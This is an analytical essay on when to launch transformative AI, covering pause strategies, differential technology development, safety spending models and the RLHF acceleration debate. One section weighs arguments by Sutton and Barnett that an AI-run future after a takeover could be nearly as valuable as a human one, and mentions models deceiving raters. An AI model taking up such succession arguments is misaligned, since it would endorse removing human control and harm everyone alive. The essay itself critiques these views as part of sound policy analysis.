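Past empires fell partly because their leaders died, their soldiers rebelled or their rivals grew stronger. AI might remove all three causes, so the fall of those empires is weaker evidence than it first appears that future regimes would also fall. Lock-in may still be unlikely, because competing AI systems could undermine one another, and a government that seems permanent could make an error that destroys it.

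Work on quality can be worthwhile even if lock-in is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that choices around the launch last, and a reform would raise the quality of the future from 10% to 15% in that case. Expected quality rises by half a percentage point, and the expected value of the future rises from 0.08 to 0.084. This gain is twice the benefit of the first year of waiting. But someone would have to find a reform that achieves this, and both the 10% chance and the size of the improvement are guesses.

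### Acting without knowing what the best future looks like

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is doubt about what anyone can do to improve the future's quality. Because of this doubt, he says this work is about as important as preventing catastrophe, rather than more important. He also thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best future would be like, which makes it hard to know what to aim for.

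His answer is to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Society can work towards this state and avoid catastrophes before it knows which future is best. He thinks that in such a state existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

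This advice is useful for choices that people can postpone, such as who owns distant galaxies, but less useful when waiting is itself a choice. If companies create digital minds before anyone agrees on their rights, those minds will still have some legal status in the meantime, and under present rules someone would own them. People may have to choose the error that is easiest to correct, for instance by creating fewer digital minds until they understand them better.

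MacAskill also accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favor work on survival. For example, a parent deciding whether to support a launch has good reason to care more about whether her children survive it than about who will own other galaxies in a million years.

### If unaligned AI inherits the future

If an AI takeover killed everyone, AI systems might still build a civilisation. The earlier calculations gave this outcome a value of zero, but some people think it could be worth a lot. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that utilitarians have only weak reasons to think a future under human control would be much better than one under unaligned AI.

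Barnett compares AI with people as they are. Most people aren't utilitarians, and they spend most of their money on themselves and their families. AI that did what they wanted would mainly serve those preferences, so it wouldn't necessarily create as much well-being as possible. Unaligned AI might have experiences and preferences of its own, and it might also absorb some human values because it learns from human writing.

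To see how this affects timing on the total view, let *k* be the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a successful launch. A failed launch then loses only 1 − *k* of that value. If waiting a year loses a share *c* of the future's value, the break-even reduction in launch risk becomes

*d* = [1 / (1 − *k*) − *p*] × *c* / (1 − *c*).

The table applies this to the running example. It assumes that other dangers pose a 0.1% yearly risk and that every failed launch leads to an AI civilisation which is then safe from those dangers.

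| Value of an AI-run future compared with a successful launch | Break-even reduction for the first year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 percentage points | 29 years |
| 50% | 0.18 points | 22 years |
| 90% | 0.98 points | 7 years |
| 95% | 1.98 points | 7 months |
| 99% | 10 points | launch at once |

Barnett's view therefore weakens the case for waiting, but it justifies launching today only for someone very optimistic about AI successors. At 90%, the first year of waiting still removes about twice as much risk as needed to justify the delay. The table also exaggerates the effect of his view, because some catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill everyone without leaving an AI civilisation behind.

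Low expectations of humanity make the AI-run future look better by comparison. If humans would achieve only 10% of the best feasible future, an unaligned AI would need to achieve only 9% to reach the 90% row. If good futures are rare, humans might fail to reach one too, so rarity alone doesn't show that human control is much better.

There are several reasons to think that AI would do worse. One is that nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, and on most moral views a universe of intelligent machines without experiences would have no value. If there were a 50% chance that the successors had experiences, and their future would in that case be 60% as good as a successful launch, its expected value would be 30% of that of a successful launch. The best wait would then be about 26 years, only three years shorter than if their future were worth nothing.

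An AI that can feel wouldn't necessarily create a good future. It might want something that has little value, or treat other digital minds as tools. If it created enough suffering, its future could be worse than extinction. Killing eight billion people to get power would be some evidence that it would treat others badly. Humans are selfish too, but some care about strangers and future generations, and those people could trade for resources to help them.

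A takeover would also be terrible for everyone alive today, however happy the successors were. On the person-affecting view, the successors' happiness wouldn't make up for the deaths at all. On the total view, the happiness of new beings could in principle outweigh the killing, but someone can accept that view of value and still think it wrong to kill people to replace them with happier beings.

People who keep control can also decide to create AI successors later, once they know whether such systems have experiences and what they want. If a misaligned system takes over, nobody will be able to reverse its decision. Barnett could reply that humans may never give up power voluntarily, even to beings who would use it better. The worry is fair, given how people treat animals when kindness is inconvenient. But it is a reason to plan for sharing power with AI systems that turn out to deserve it,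 and people can't make a good plan until they know what those systems are like.

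## Choosing what to speed up and what to fund

Few people will ever decide when to launch a transformative AI, but researchers choose projects, foundations choose grants, and governments choose which research to fund. Many of these choices barely affect when transformative AI arrives but can change how dangerous it is, so people often don't have to choose between speed and safety.

### Changing the order of inventions

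Powerful quantum computers could break most of today's encryption and expose the data it protects. Cryptographers are already building new encryption that such computers shouldn't be able to break. If people adopt it before the computers arrive, the danger is much smaller, and nobody has to delay quantum computing. Sandberg gives this as a clear case of changing the order in which technologies arrive in *Differential Technology Development*.

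Bostrom proposed this strategy, differential technological development, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the idea to AI. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed it into guidance for governments, companies and funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They recommend advancing three kinds of protective technology: safety, defensive and substitute. In AI, a method for making models honest would be a safety technology, because it changes the dangerous system itself. Better protection against hacking would be defensive. A narrow tool that did the work of a riskier autonomous agent would be a substitute.

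Changing the order is attractive partly because bans often fail. Bostrom conjectures that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. Sandberg reviews past attempts at control and finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. That helps explain why governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons but failed to contain strong encryption, which anyone can copy.

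Even if people will eventually invent everything, the order can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

A single funder can also speed up a protective technology without anyone's permission, whereas a ban fails if a few people ignore it. Governments that supported solar power early helped make it cheap for everyone, because the price of panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled.

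It isn't always obvious which technology should come first. *Superintelligence* considers whether to build brain emulations (working software copies of human brains) before other kinds of advanced AI. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, emulations might inherit human values and be easier to predict, but research on them could produce brain-inspired AI by accident. Even if the research succeeded, humanity might have to survive two transitions, first to emulations and then to AI. Bostrom thought that starting with emulations would probably make the first transition safer, but he was unsure whether it would make the two together safer.

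### Defense without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this strategy "d/acc", which he defines in *d/acc* (2025) as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that favor defenders over attackers without giving a central authority more power. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop with air filters, pocket virus detectors and vaccine instructions that any modern hospital can use. Constant mass surveillance might also stop it, but it could keep a tyrant in power, so decentralization is mainly a way to protect the quality of the future.

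Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, objects that defensive technologies are surprisingly hard to separate from offensive ones. A vaccine saves lives, but a government can withhold it from its enemies, and many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. Experts also misjudge which research has military uses. Sandberg recounts that Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on avoiding radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber.

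Buterin accepts that any classification will be imperfect. Sandberg replies that people can still judge many cases, particularly when the danger is part of what a technology does, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, people can see without a study that making a virus more contagious could cause an accident.

Funders can also ask whether a particular project, shared in a particular way, helps defenders more than attackers, instead of classifying whole technologies. A program that finds security flaws could help both, but giving it to the maintainers of important software three months before anyone else would mainly help defenders. This is harder with general improvements to AI, which make models better at almost everything. The objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about general AI research, but not to stop funding air filters.

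Nielsen also asks who would pay for safety. Companies have too little reason to provide it, because it benefits people who haven't bought it. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He also worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to destroy civilization that no defense could stop. If such recipes exist, building defenses faster wouldn't be enough, and people would have to avoid discovering them.

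The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defenses could take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. His answer is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. So even a leading advocate of speeding up defense accepts that people may sometimes have to slow the development of dangerous technology as well.

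### Four questions about any project

To judge a project, people can compare the world with it to the world without it:

1. How much earlier or later does the launch happen?
2. How much does the project change the launch risk on any given date?
3. How does it change the quality of the future if the launch succeeds?
4. What would other people have done if nobody had carried out the project?

The last question affects all the other answers. Let *b* be the number of percentage points by which the project lowers the risk on a given date, *w* the number of weeks by which it brings the launch forward, and *f* the weekly fall in risk from ordinary safety work. The project changes launch risk by

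*f* × *w* − *b*.

A positive result means the launch becomes more dangerous. The table gives rough answers for five common choices.

| Action | Launch date | Risk on a given date | Quality of the future | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Little change if it only finds flaws | Lower if developers use the results | Depends on who controls the AI | Others may do the work later |
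| Biodefense | Almost no change | Lower risk of AI-assisted pandemics | Better if it avoids mass surveillance | Companies would pay for little of it |
| Chip export controls | Later for countries denied chips | Lower if the leader uses its lead for safety, higher if rivals cut corners | Depends on who gains power | Rivals could buy more chips |
| Safety work that also improves capabilities | Earlier | Lower | Depends on who uses the AI | Companies may do much of it anyway |
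| A job at a leading laboratory | Earlier if the work improves capabilities | Lower if the work improves safety | Depends on the person's influence | Someone else probably takes the job |

Biodefense is a good choice for funding because it hardly affects AI development and is useful even if AI never becomes dangerous. It also makes waiting safer. If it halved the yearly risk from everything except the launch, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the best wait on the total view would grow from 29 years to about 36.

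Chip export controls are much harder to judge. They could give the leading country's companies time for safety tests, but those companies might use the time to build more powerful models. Someone who supports the controls for safety reasons should be able to explain why the companies would spend the extra time on safety work.

Taking a job at an AI lab may matter less than it seems. If the next-best applicant would do 90% as much, taking the job adds only a tenth of the work. This reduces both the harm from a capabilities job and the benefit from a safety job. But one applicant might refuse to approve a dangerous launch that the other would allow, and that difference could matter more than all their research.

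### A safety project that costs a week

Suppose a launch is due in a year, when the risk in the running example would be 18%. A project would lower the risk for any given launch date by 0.01 percentage points. But it would also make models more useful, which would attract investment and bring the launch forward by a week. At that stage, ordinary safety work lowers the risk by about 0.04 points a week. Because a week of that work would be lost, the project would raise the risk at launch by about 0.03 points overall.

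To lower the risk overall, the project would have to bring the launch forward by less than two days. But several other changes would also reverse the result:

- **Safety progress is slow.** If launch risk falls by less than about 2.6% a year, a lost week adds less than 0.01 points.
- **The launch is far away.** If it is more than about 13 years off, most of the risk will already be gone by then, so losing a week matters less. This assumes that the project still removes 0.01 points.
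- **Competitors would have caused the same speed-up.** If there is at least a 75% chance that they would have made models just as useful without the safety benefit, the project's own effect on the date is small enough to make it worthwhile.
- **The project helps other researchers.** If it makes the remaining year of safety work at least 1.5% more productive, that extra work makes up the difference.
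- **The launch date doesn't move.** The project might bring forward the date when the system is ready, while the company still launches on the original date. Researchers would then get an extra week to test the finished system.

A project that brings the launch forward by a week but adds 0.03 percentage points of risk could still be worthwhile, because people would get the benefits sooner. For people alive today, if 0.75% of them die each year, launching a week earlier is worth only about 0.01 points of added risk, so the project isn't worthwhile. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the week is worth nearly 0.04 points, so the project is worthwhile. On the total view, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers, the week is worth less than 0.002 points, so the project isn't worthwhile.

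### Whether learning from human feedback sped up AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted models to do what people intend. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success attracted a lot of money and attention to AI.

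Christiano defends his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study harder problems. They can theorize about how a model might deceive the people rating it, but they will learn more by training one and looking for the deception. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other while a person judges, also build on RLHF.

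Christiano argues that RLHF did little to speed up AI, because other methods worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He adds that avoiding it might have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and progress was more sudden once they noticed their mistake. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so he doesn't think delaying the earlier systems gains much. His "wild" guess is that all his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

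In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that the effect was much larger. He thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and he thought that training on good example conversations would have produced a similar product.

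Habryka later cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as evidence that companies had no good substitute for RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. The evidence is weak because he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

At the rate of 0.04 points a week, three days would add about 0.02 points to launch risk, and half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would add about 0.15 to 0.3 points. RLHF lowered the risk overall only if it contributed as much to safety as the whole field would normally achieve in the time lost. That seems easy for a basic technique if the loss was three days, but much less certain if it was two months.

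It also matters which weeks of preparation people lost. Christiano notes that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. If ChatGPT made the world take AI seriously, and RLHF brought both that moment and the launch of transformative AI forward by a week, people lost a week from before ChatGPT, when little safety work was happening, and the period of serious preparation stayed the same length. But if safety work depends more on the calendar, for instance because students need years to qualify or governments need years to pass laws, they lost a week when much more would have been happening.

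Habryka was even more worried about the number of companies joining the race. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AI laboratories and that their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford, and that sudden progress could make the public demand it. Either effect could matter more than transformative AI arriving a few weeks earlier or later.

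Christiano convincingly rebuts the claim that safety researchers should avoid anything useful. Companies will try to make models useful anyway, and researchers can't fix problems they refuse to study. But he probably underestimated how much a better product can change an industry. He also concedes that some follow-up work didn't succeed until models were far larger than he expected, so he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on research better suited to small models.

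*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) extends the objection to alignment research in general. Nielsen thinks the main danger comes from the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to make terrible weapons. A model that reliably obeys its users is easier to sell, so alignment work can hasten that danger even if no AI escapes human control. This is a good reason to ask who will control an aligned system, but a weaker objection to work that finds dangerous flaws without making models more attractive to customers.

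### How much money safety could justify

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

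American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head. This calculation counts only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to argue for preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of future generations alone, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from present voters.

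In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for several years and then face a single risk of extinction. If they spend a share *s* of their income on safety, the best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls if people spend 1% more, *δ* is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. People should therefore spend more if spending is effective at reducing the risk, the risk is large, or they value their lives highly.

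His main example has a 1% risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimal share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

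Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%. In a third of them, the recommended spending was zero, because the risk was small or money did too little to reduce it.

But these shares are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about $88,000, using Jones's figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption. He values the average person's remaining life at the end of the decade at $7.5 million, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $25,000. The calculation appears to measure the value of life in single years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year blocks, which understates the cost by a factor of ten.

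After correcting for this, the answers for a 1% risk apply to a 10% risk instead. The table keeps Jones's other assumptions.

| Extinction risk without safety spending | Best yearly spending in the March 2025 paper | Best yearly spending after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | nothing |
| 5% | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | not given | 15.8% |
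| 20% | not given | about 23% |

With the correction, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 2.4%, and it would be zero in most of the simulations. But Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk over the next decade is that high, the case for very large spending still holds.

The model's estimates for small sums are also pessimistic. They imply that the first $1 billion would lower a 1% risk of extinction by only about 0.00001 percentage points. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. A $1 billion program is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.00003 percentage points, or three in ten million. The first billion could easily be three times as effective as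 the model assumes, because funders can start with the best projects. The case for spending that first billion is much safer than the case for spending any particular share of GDP.

Current spending seems to be tiny by comparison. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with the help of AI, claims that spending is more than 1,000 times too low. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, so current spending would be less than $290 million a year. That figure is unreliable, partly because it is unclear what counts as safety. A company could include monitoring its own models, or training them to be polite to customers. But even $3 billion a year would be only about 0.01% of GDP.

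Spending 100 times as much wouldn't buy 100 times as much useful research, at least at first, because there are too few experienced researchers. Some of the money could instead go to things other industries already know how to provide, such as secure data centers, vaccine factories and better ventilation.

Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would make AI development more expensive and might delay the launch, while the research could lower the risk of launching on any given date. But if the money went to projects like the one that loses a week, it could offset some of the tax's benefit.

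## Testing whether a slowdown would work in practice

The calculations so far assumed that people could choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that nobody has that control. Companies and governments want different dates, and trying to delay the launch can itself cause harm.

Suppose a year's delay would lower launch risk by two percentage points, and a campaign for it has a 60% chance of succeeding. If failure means a botched law that raises the risk by four points, the campaign raises the risk by 0.4 points on average. It wouldn't be worth starting, even though the delay itself would be worth having.

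### Three ways to pause

The developer in front could give up some of its technological lead to take extra precautions, a government could order every developer in its country to stop, or many countries could agree on a prohibition. The table follows Bostrom's comparison of these three options.

| Form of pause | How long it could last | What enforces it | Chance of becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
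| Leader uses up its lead | Until a competitor catches up, probably a few months | Only the leader's own decision | Very low |
| Government moratorium | As long as the government keeps it | National law, which can't reach developers abroad and may exempt the military | Higher |
| International prohibition | Indefinitely | A treaty with inspections | Highest, because development couldn't continue anywhere |

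Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if government officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh its benefit. In the running example, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers, launching today gives humanity an 80% chance of a good future and launching in ten years gives 92%. If a future without transformative AI is worth nothing by comparison, a ten-year worldwide ban is better than launching today only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 13%. For a one-year ban, the limit is about 2%. The true limits are higher, because people could live well for centuries without superintelligence and might find other ways to make themselves safe. Still, anyone proposing a ban should say what would end it.

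Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were about to arrive, neither would have a lead to use up by pausing alone. Both could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. This looks like the best way to get a short pause, since it has an end date and neither side gains on the other. Smaller experiments would continue, so some overhang could still build up.

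A government could also let developers continue once they meet a safety standard. In theory, this might be better than a ban because the pause would end when the danger did. But officials would have to write the standard precisely enough to apply it to systems nobody has built yet.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most involve displacing research, handing it to the military, discrediting safety work or concentrating power. The early signs in the table are not from his paper.

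| Mechanism | How it does harm | What people would see early |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Research moves to less careful developers or countries, or into secret programs | Chips and researchers moving abroad; data centers whose owners can't explain their power use |
| Militarization | A national security exemption shifts work to the military, with less openness and more interest in destructive uses | Military AI budgets rising while civilian training stops; researchers no longer publishing safety results |
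| Discredit | A pause comes too early, or warnings come true too late, and people stop listening | Longer safety reports but no changed launches; safety researchers losing funds; opinion splitting by party |
| Concentrated power | Officials build a strong system of control and use it for other purposes | Emergency powers renewed without a vote; inspectors collecting data unrelated to AI; exemptions for favored companies |

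People had already reported some of these signs by the end of 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that while Anthropic held back its next model, Google released four frontier models (models at the leading edge of capability) between mid-October and November 18. This is consistent with displacement between companies, although Google might have released them anyway. Governments were meanwhile restricting some forms of displacement between countries. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which makes it harder for foreign developers to rent chips they can't buy. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

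That objection also involves the risk of militarization. A call to slow down signals to every government that AI is powerful enough to fight over, and a rival may see it as a trick. Alberto says that Xi Jinping described Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused its supporters of trying to preserve American dominance.

The risk of discredit is harder to see, because a company can meet every formal requirement and still build something dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance how dangerous a model will become. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they fear that approving models case by case would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The blogger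 thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. Anthropic says it wants regulation, so if he is right, less willing companies will also find such rules easy to satisfy on paper.

On concentrated power, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker reports that he also thinks rules only large companies can afford to follow would keep out their competitors. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare small companies much of that burden, but any plan that lets a regulator stop training would still need safeguards against misuse of that power. It would help to let courts overrule the regulator and to have its powers expire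 unless a legislature renews them.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these failures, so the length of his list is weak evidence of how likely a pause is to go wrong. A pause by one leading company avoids most of these failures. He also notes that a failed campaign for a pause can do some good, for instance if governments fund more safety research because that is easier to accept than a pause.

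### If one developer stops

The commonest argument against pausing alone is that a less careful developer would take the lead. Suppose the leader could launch today at a 20% risk. If it pauses for a year and keeps its lead, it launches at 18%. If a less careful rival overtakes it, the rival launches at the end of the year at 30%. Let *q* be the probability that the leader loses its lead. The expected risk after a pause is

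18% × (1 − *q*) + 30% × *q* = 18% + 12 points × *q*.

This is below 20% as long as *q* is less than about 17%. The leader therefore needs to be at least 83% sure of staying in front. If we also count the other losses from waiting a year, the limit on *q* falls to 16% on the total view and 12% for people alive today.

The table gives the highest acceptable chance of losing the lead, which depends on how much worse the rival is and how much the leader achieves during the pause. The last column uses Bostrom's rates for the first year after the finished system exists, when safety work would lower the risk from 20% to 11.4%.

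| Rival's launch risk | Ordinary year of safety work | First year with the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 50% | 81% |
| 25% | 29% | 63% |
| 30% | 17% | 46% |
| 50% | 6% | 22% |

A rival might also overtake the leader without any pause, so only the extra chance of losing the lead counts against pausing. If there was already a 10% chance of being overtaken, going ahead carries an expected risk of 21%, and the leader can accept up to a 25% chance of losing its lead by pausing.

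Freedom Bunker relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With leads this short, a company that paused alone for a year would almost certainly fall behind. If it is certain to fall behind, the pause lowers the risk only if the new leader would launch at a risk below 20%. The new leader would then have to be more careful than the old leader is today.

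Six weeks is more realistic but achieves less. At the usual rate of 10% a year, six weeks of safety work lowers the risk by about 0.24 percentage points, so even a 3% chance of losing the lead to the 30% rival would outweigh that benefit. At Bostrom's rate for the first months with the finished system, six weeks lowers the risk by about 2.6 percentage points, and a 20% chance of losing the lead is acceptable.

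A company can also use its lead only once, and in the running example a three-month pause would remove about ten times as much risk at the start of Bostrom's Phase 2 as it would today. The race argument is therefore much stronger against an early pause by one company than against a late pause or an agreement that also binds its rivals.

### Whether it has to be a race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenges the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She points out that people have often held back technologies that looked useful or profitable. Scientists have pursued human cloning and geoengineering much less than they could have. Public opposition slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they agreed on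 safety rules.

These examples show that people can sometimes restrain a valuable technology, but they are weaker evidence that people could restrain AI. Few governments thought that forgoing human cloning would make them lose a war, while many think that about forgoing AI. AI also only partly meets Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban. Training the largest models requires huge, visible data centers that inspectors could find, but a great many people want the results.

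Grace also questions whether "arms race" is the right description. In an ordinary arms race, each side is safer with more weapons whatever the other side does, but with AI the winner may die along with everyone else. Suppose two developers racing would both skip safety tests, so whoever won would launch at a 35% risk. If one dropped out, the other would take its time and launch at a 30% risk. A developer that wanted to survive should then prefer to drop out, even though the other is less careful. The argument for racing works only if entering the race makes the final launch safer, and people who use it often leave out the risk their own hurry adds.

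A slightly higher risk of having no future at all may be worth taking to keep a tyrant from winning, but only if a future without the tyrant would be better by enough to make up for that extra risk.

Grace adds that coordination doesn't require a world government. Many people can separately decide that something is too dangerous to build, especially once they hear that others have decided the same. Amodei makes a related claim about companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

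If a pause had the same effect, it could partly make up for a lost lead. In the example, suppose the leader's pause shamed its rival into lowering its launch risk from 30% to 25%. The leader could then accept a 29% chance of being overtaken, up from 17%. But Amodei admits that a company does more to raise others' standards when it is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Thezvi thinks this is a bad bargain, because Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and its own safety standard is still far too low.

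### Speed up, slow down or stop

People want to go faster for very different reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that fearing AI will decide to kill us is a category error, because software has no wishes of its own. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI. In a manifesto the same year, he wrote that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented, and he compared those deaths to murder. Barnett relies less on the danger being small, since he thinks a future run by unaligned AI could be nearly as valuable as one run by humans. The Trump administration has mainly wanted to stay ahead of China, and Trump long insisted that regulation would hold back American companies, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes.

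Evidence of a 20% launch risk should therefore change Andreessen's mind, but it might not change Barnett's. Someone whose main fear is China could accept that figure and still want to hurry, unless China agreed to slow down too.

Supporters of pacing want development to continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, so he feels the loss from delay personally, but he still thinks the extra time for safety work would be worth it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and AI company employees backed the idea in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

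Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think they couldn't. Thezvi asks whether Amodei would favor an indefinite pause that included every country. If so, he and supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether one could work. If not, they disagree about the danger or the benefits, and an enforceable treaty wouldn't resolve that.

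Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to doom. They want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better AI algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped work out how to do it safely. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be safe and strong public support for building it.

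People who favor pacing AI development and people who favor prohibiting it disagree most about how quickly safety work can make a launch safe. Suppose people want to wait until the launch risk is down to 1%. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, that takes a little over four years. If it starts at 95% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it takes 43 years, and a slowdown of a year or two would be almost useless. Someone who believes the second pair of numbers is no more timid than Amodei, because they are applying the same standard to a different estimate.

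Values matter too. In Bostrom's basic model for people alive today, even with a 95% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch after about 15 years, because too many of them would die during a longer wait. Waiting the full 43 years makes more sense for someone who also counts future generations. The 2025 signatories' demand for public support has little to do with the size of the risk, so they, like Häggström, could object to a fairly safe launch if most people hadn't agreed to it.

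### What companies have done about the pace

A 2023 open letter called for all AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading laboratories carried on. The letter is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since built systems far more powerful than GPT-4, and because it included no way for companies to check that the others had stopped.

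Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy applies the race argument, since the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the break-even calculation above, but if every company in a close race followed the same policy, none of them would have to pause.

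In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The table shows how far each step had got by early December.

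| Step | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it, and evaluators began work at Anthropic |
| Coordination among democracies | A voluntary accord at the White House, but no law limiting the pace |
| Global coordination | A US–China dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on training |

The companies agreed most readily to the step that slows them down least. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from customers prevents some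 misuse, but it does much less to reduce the risk from a model that helps build its own successor inside the company.

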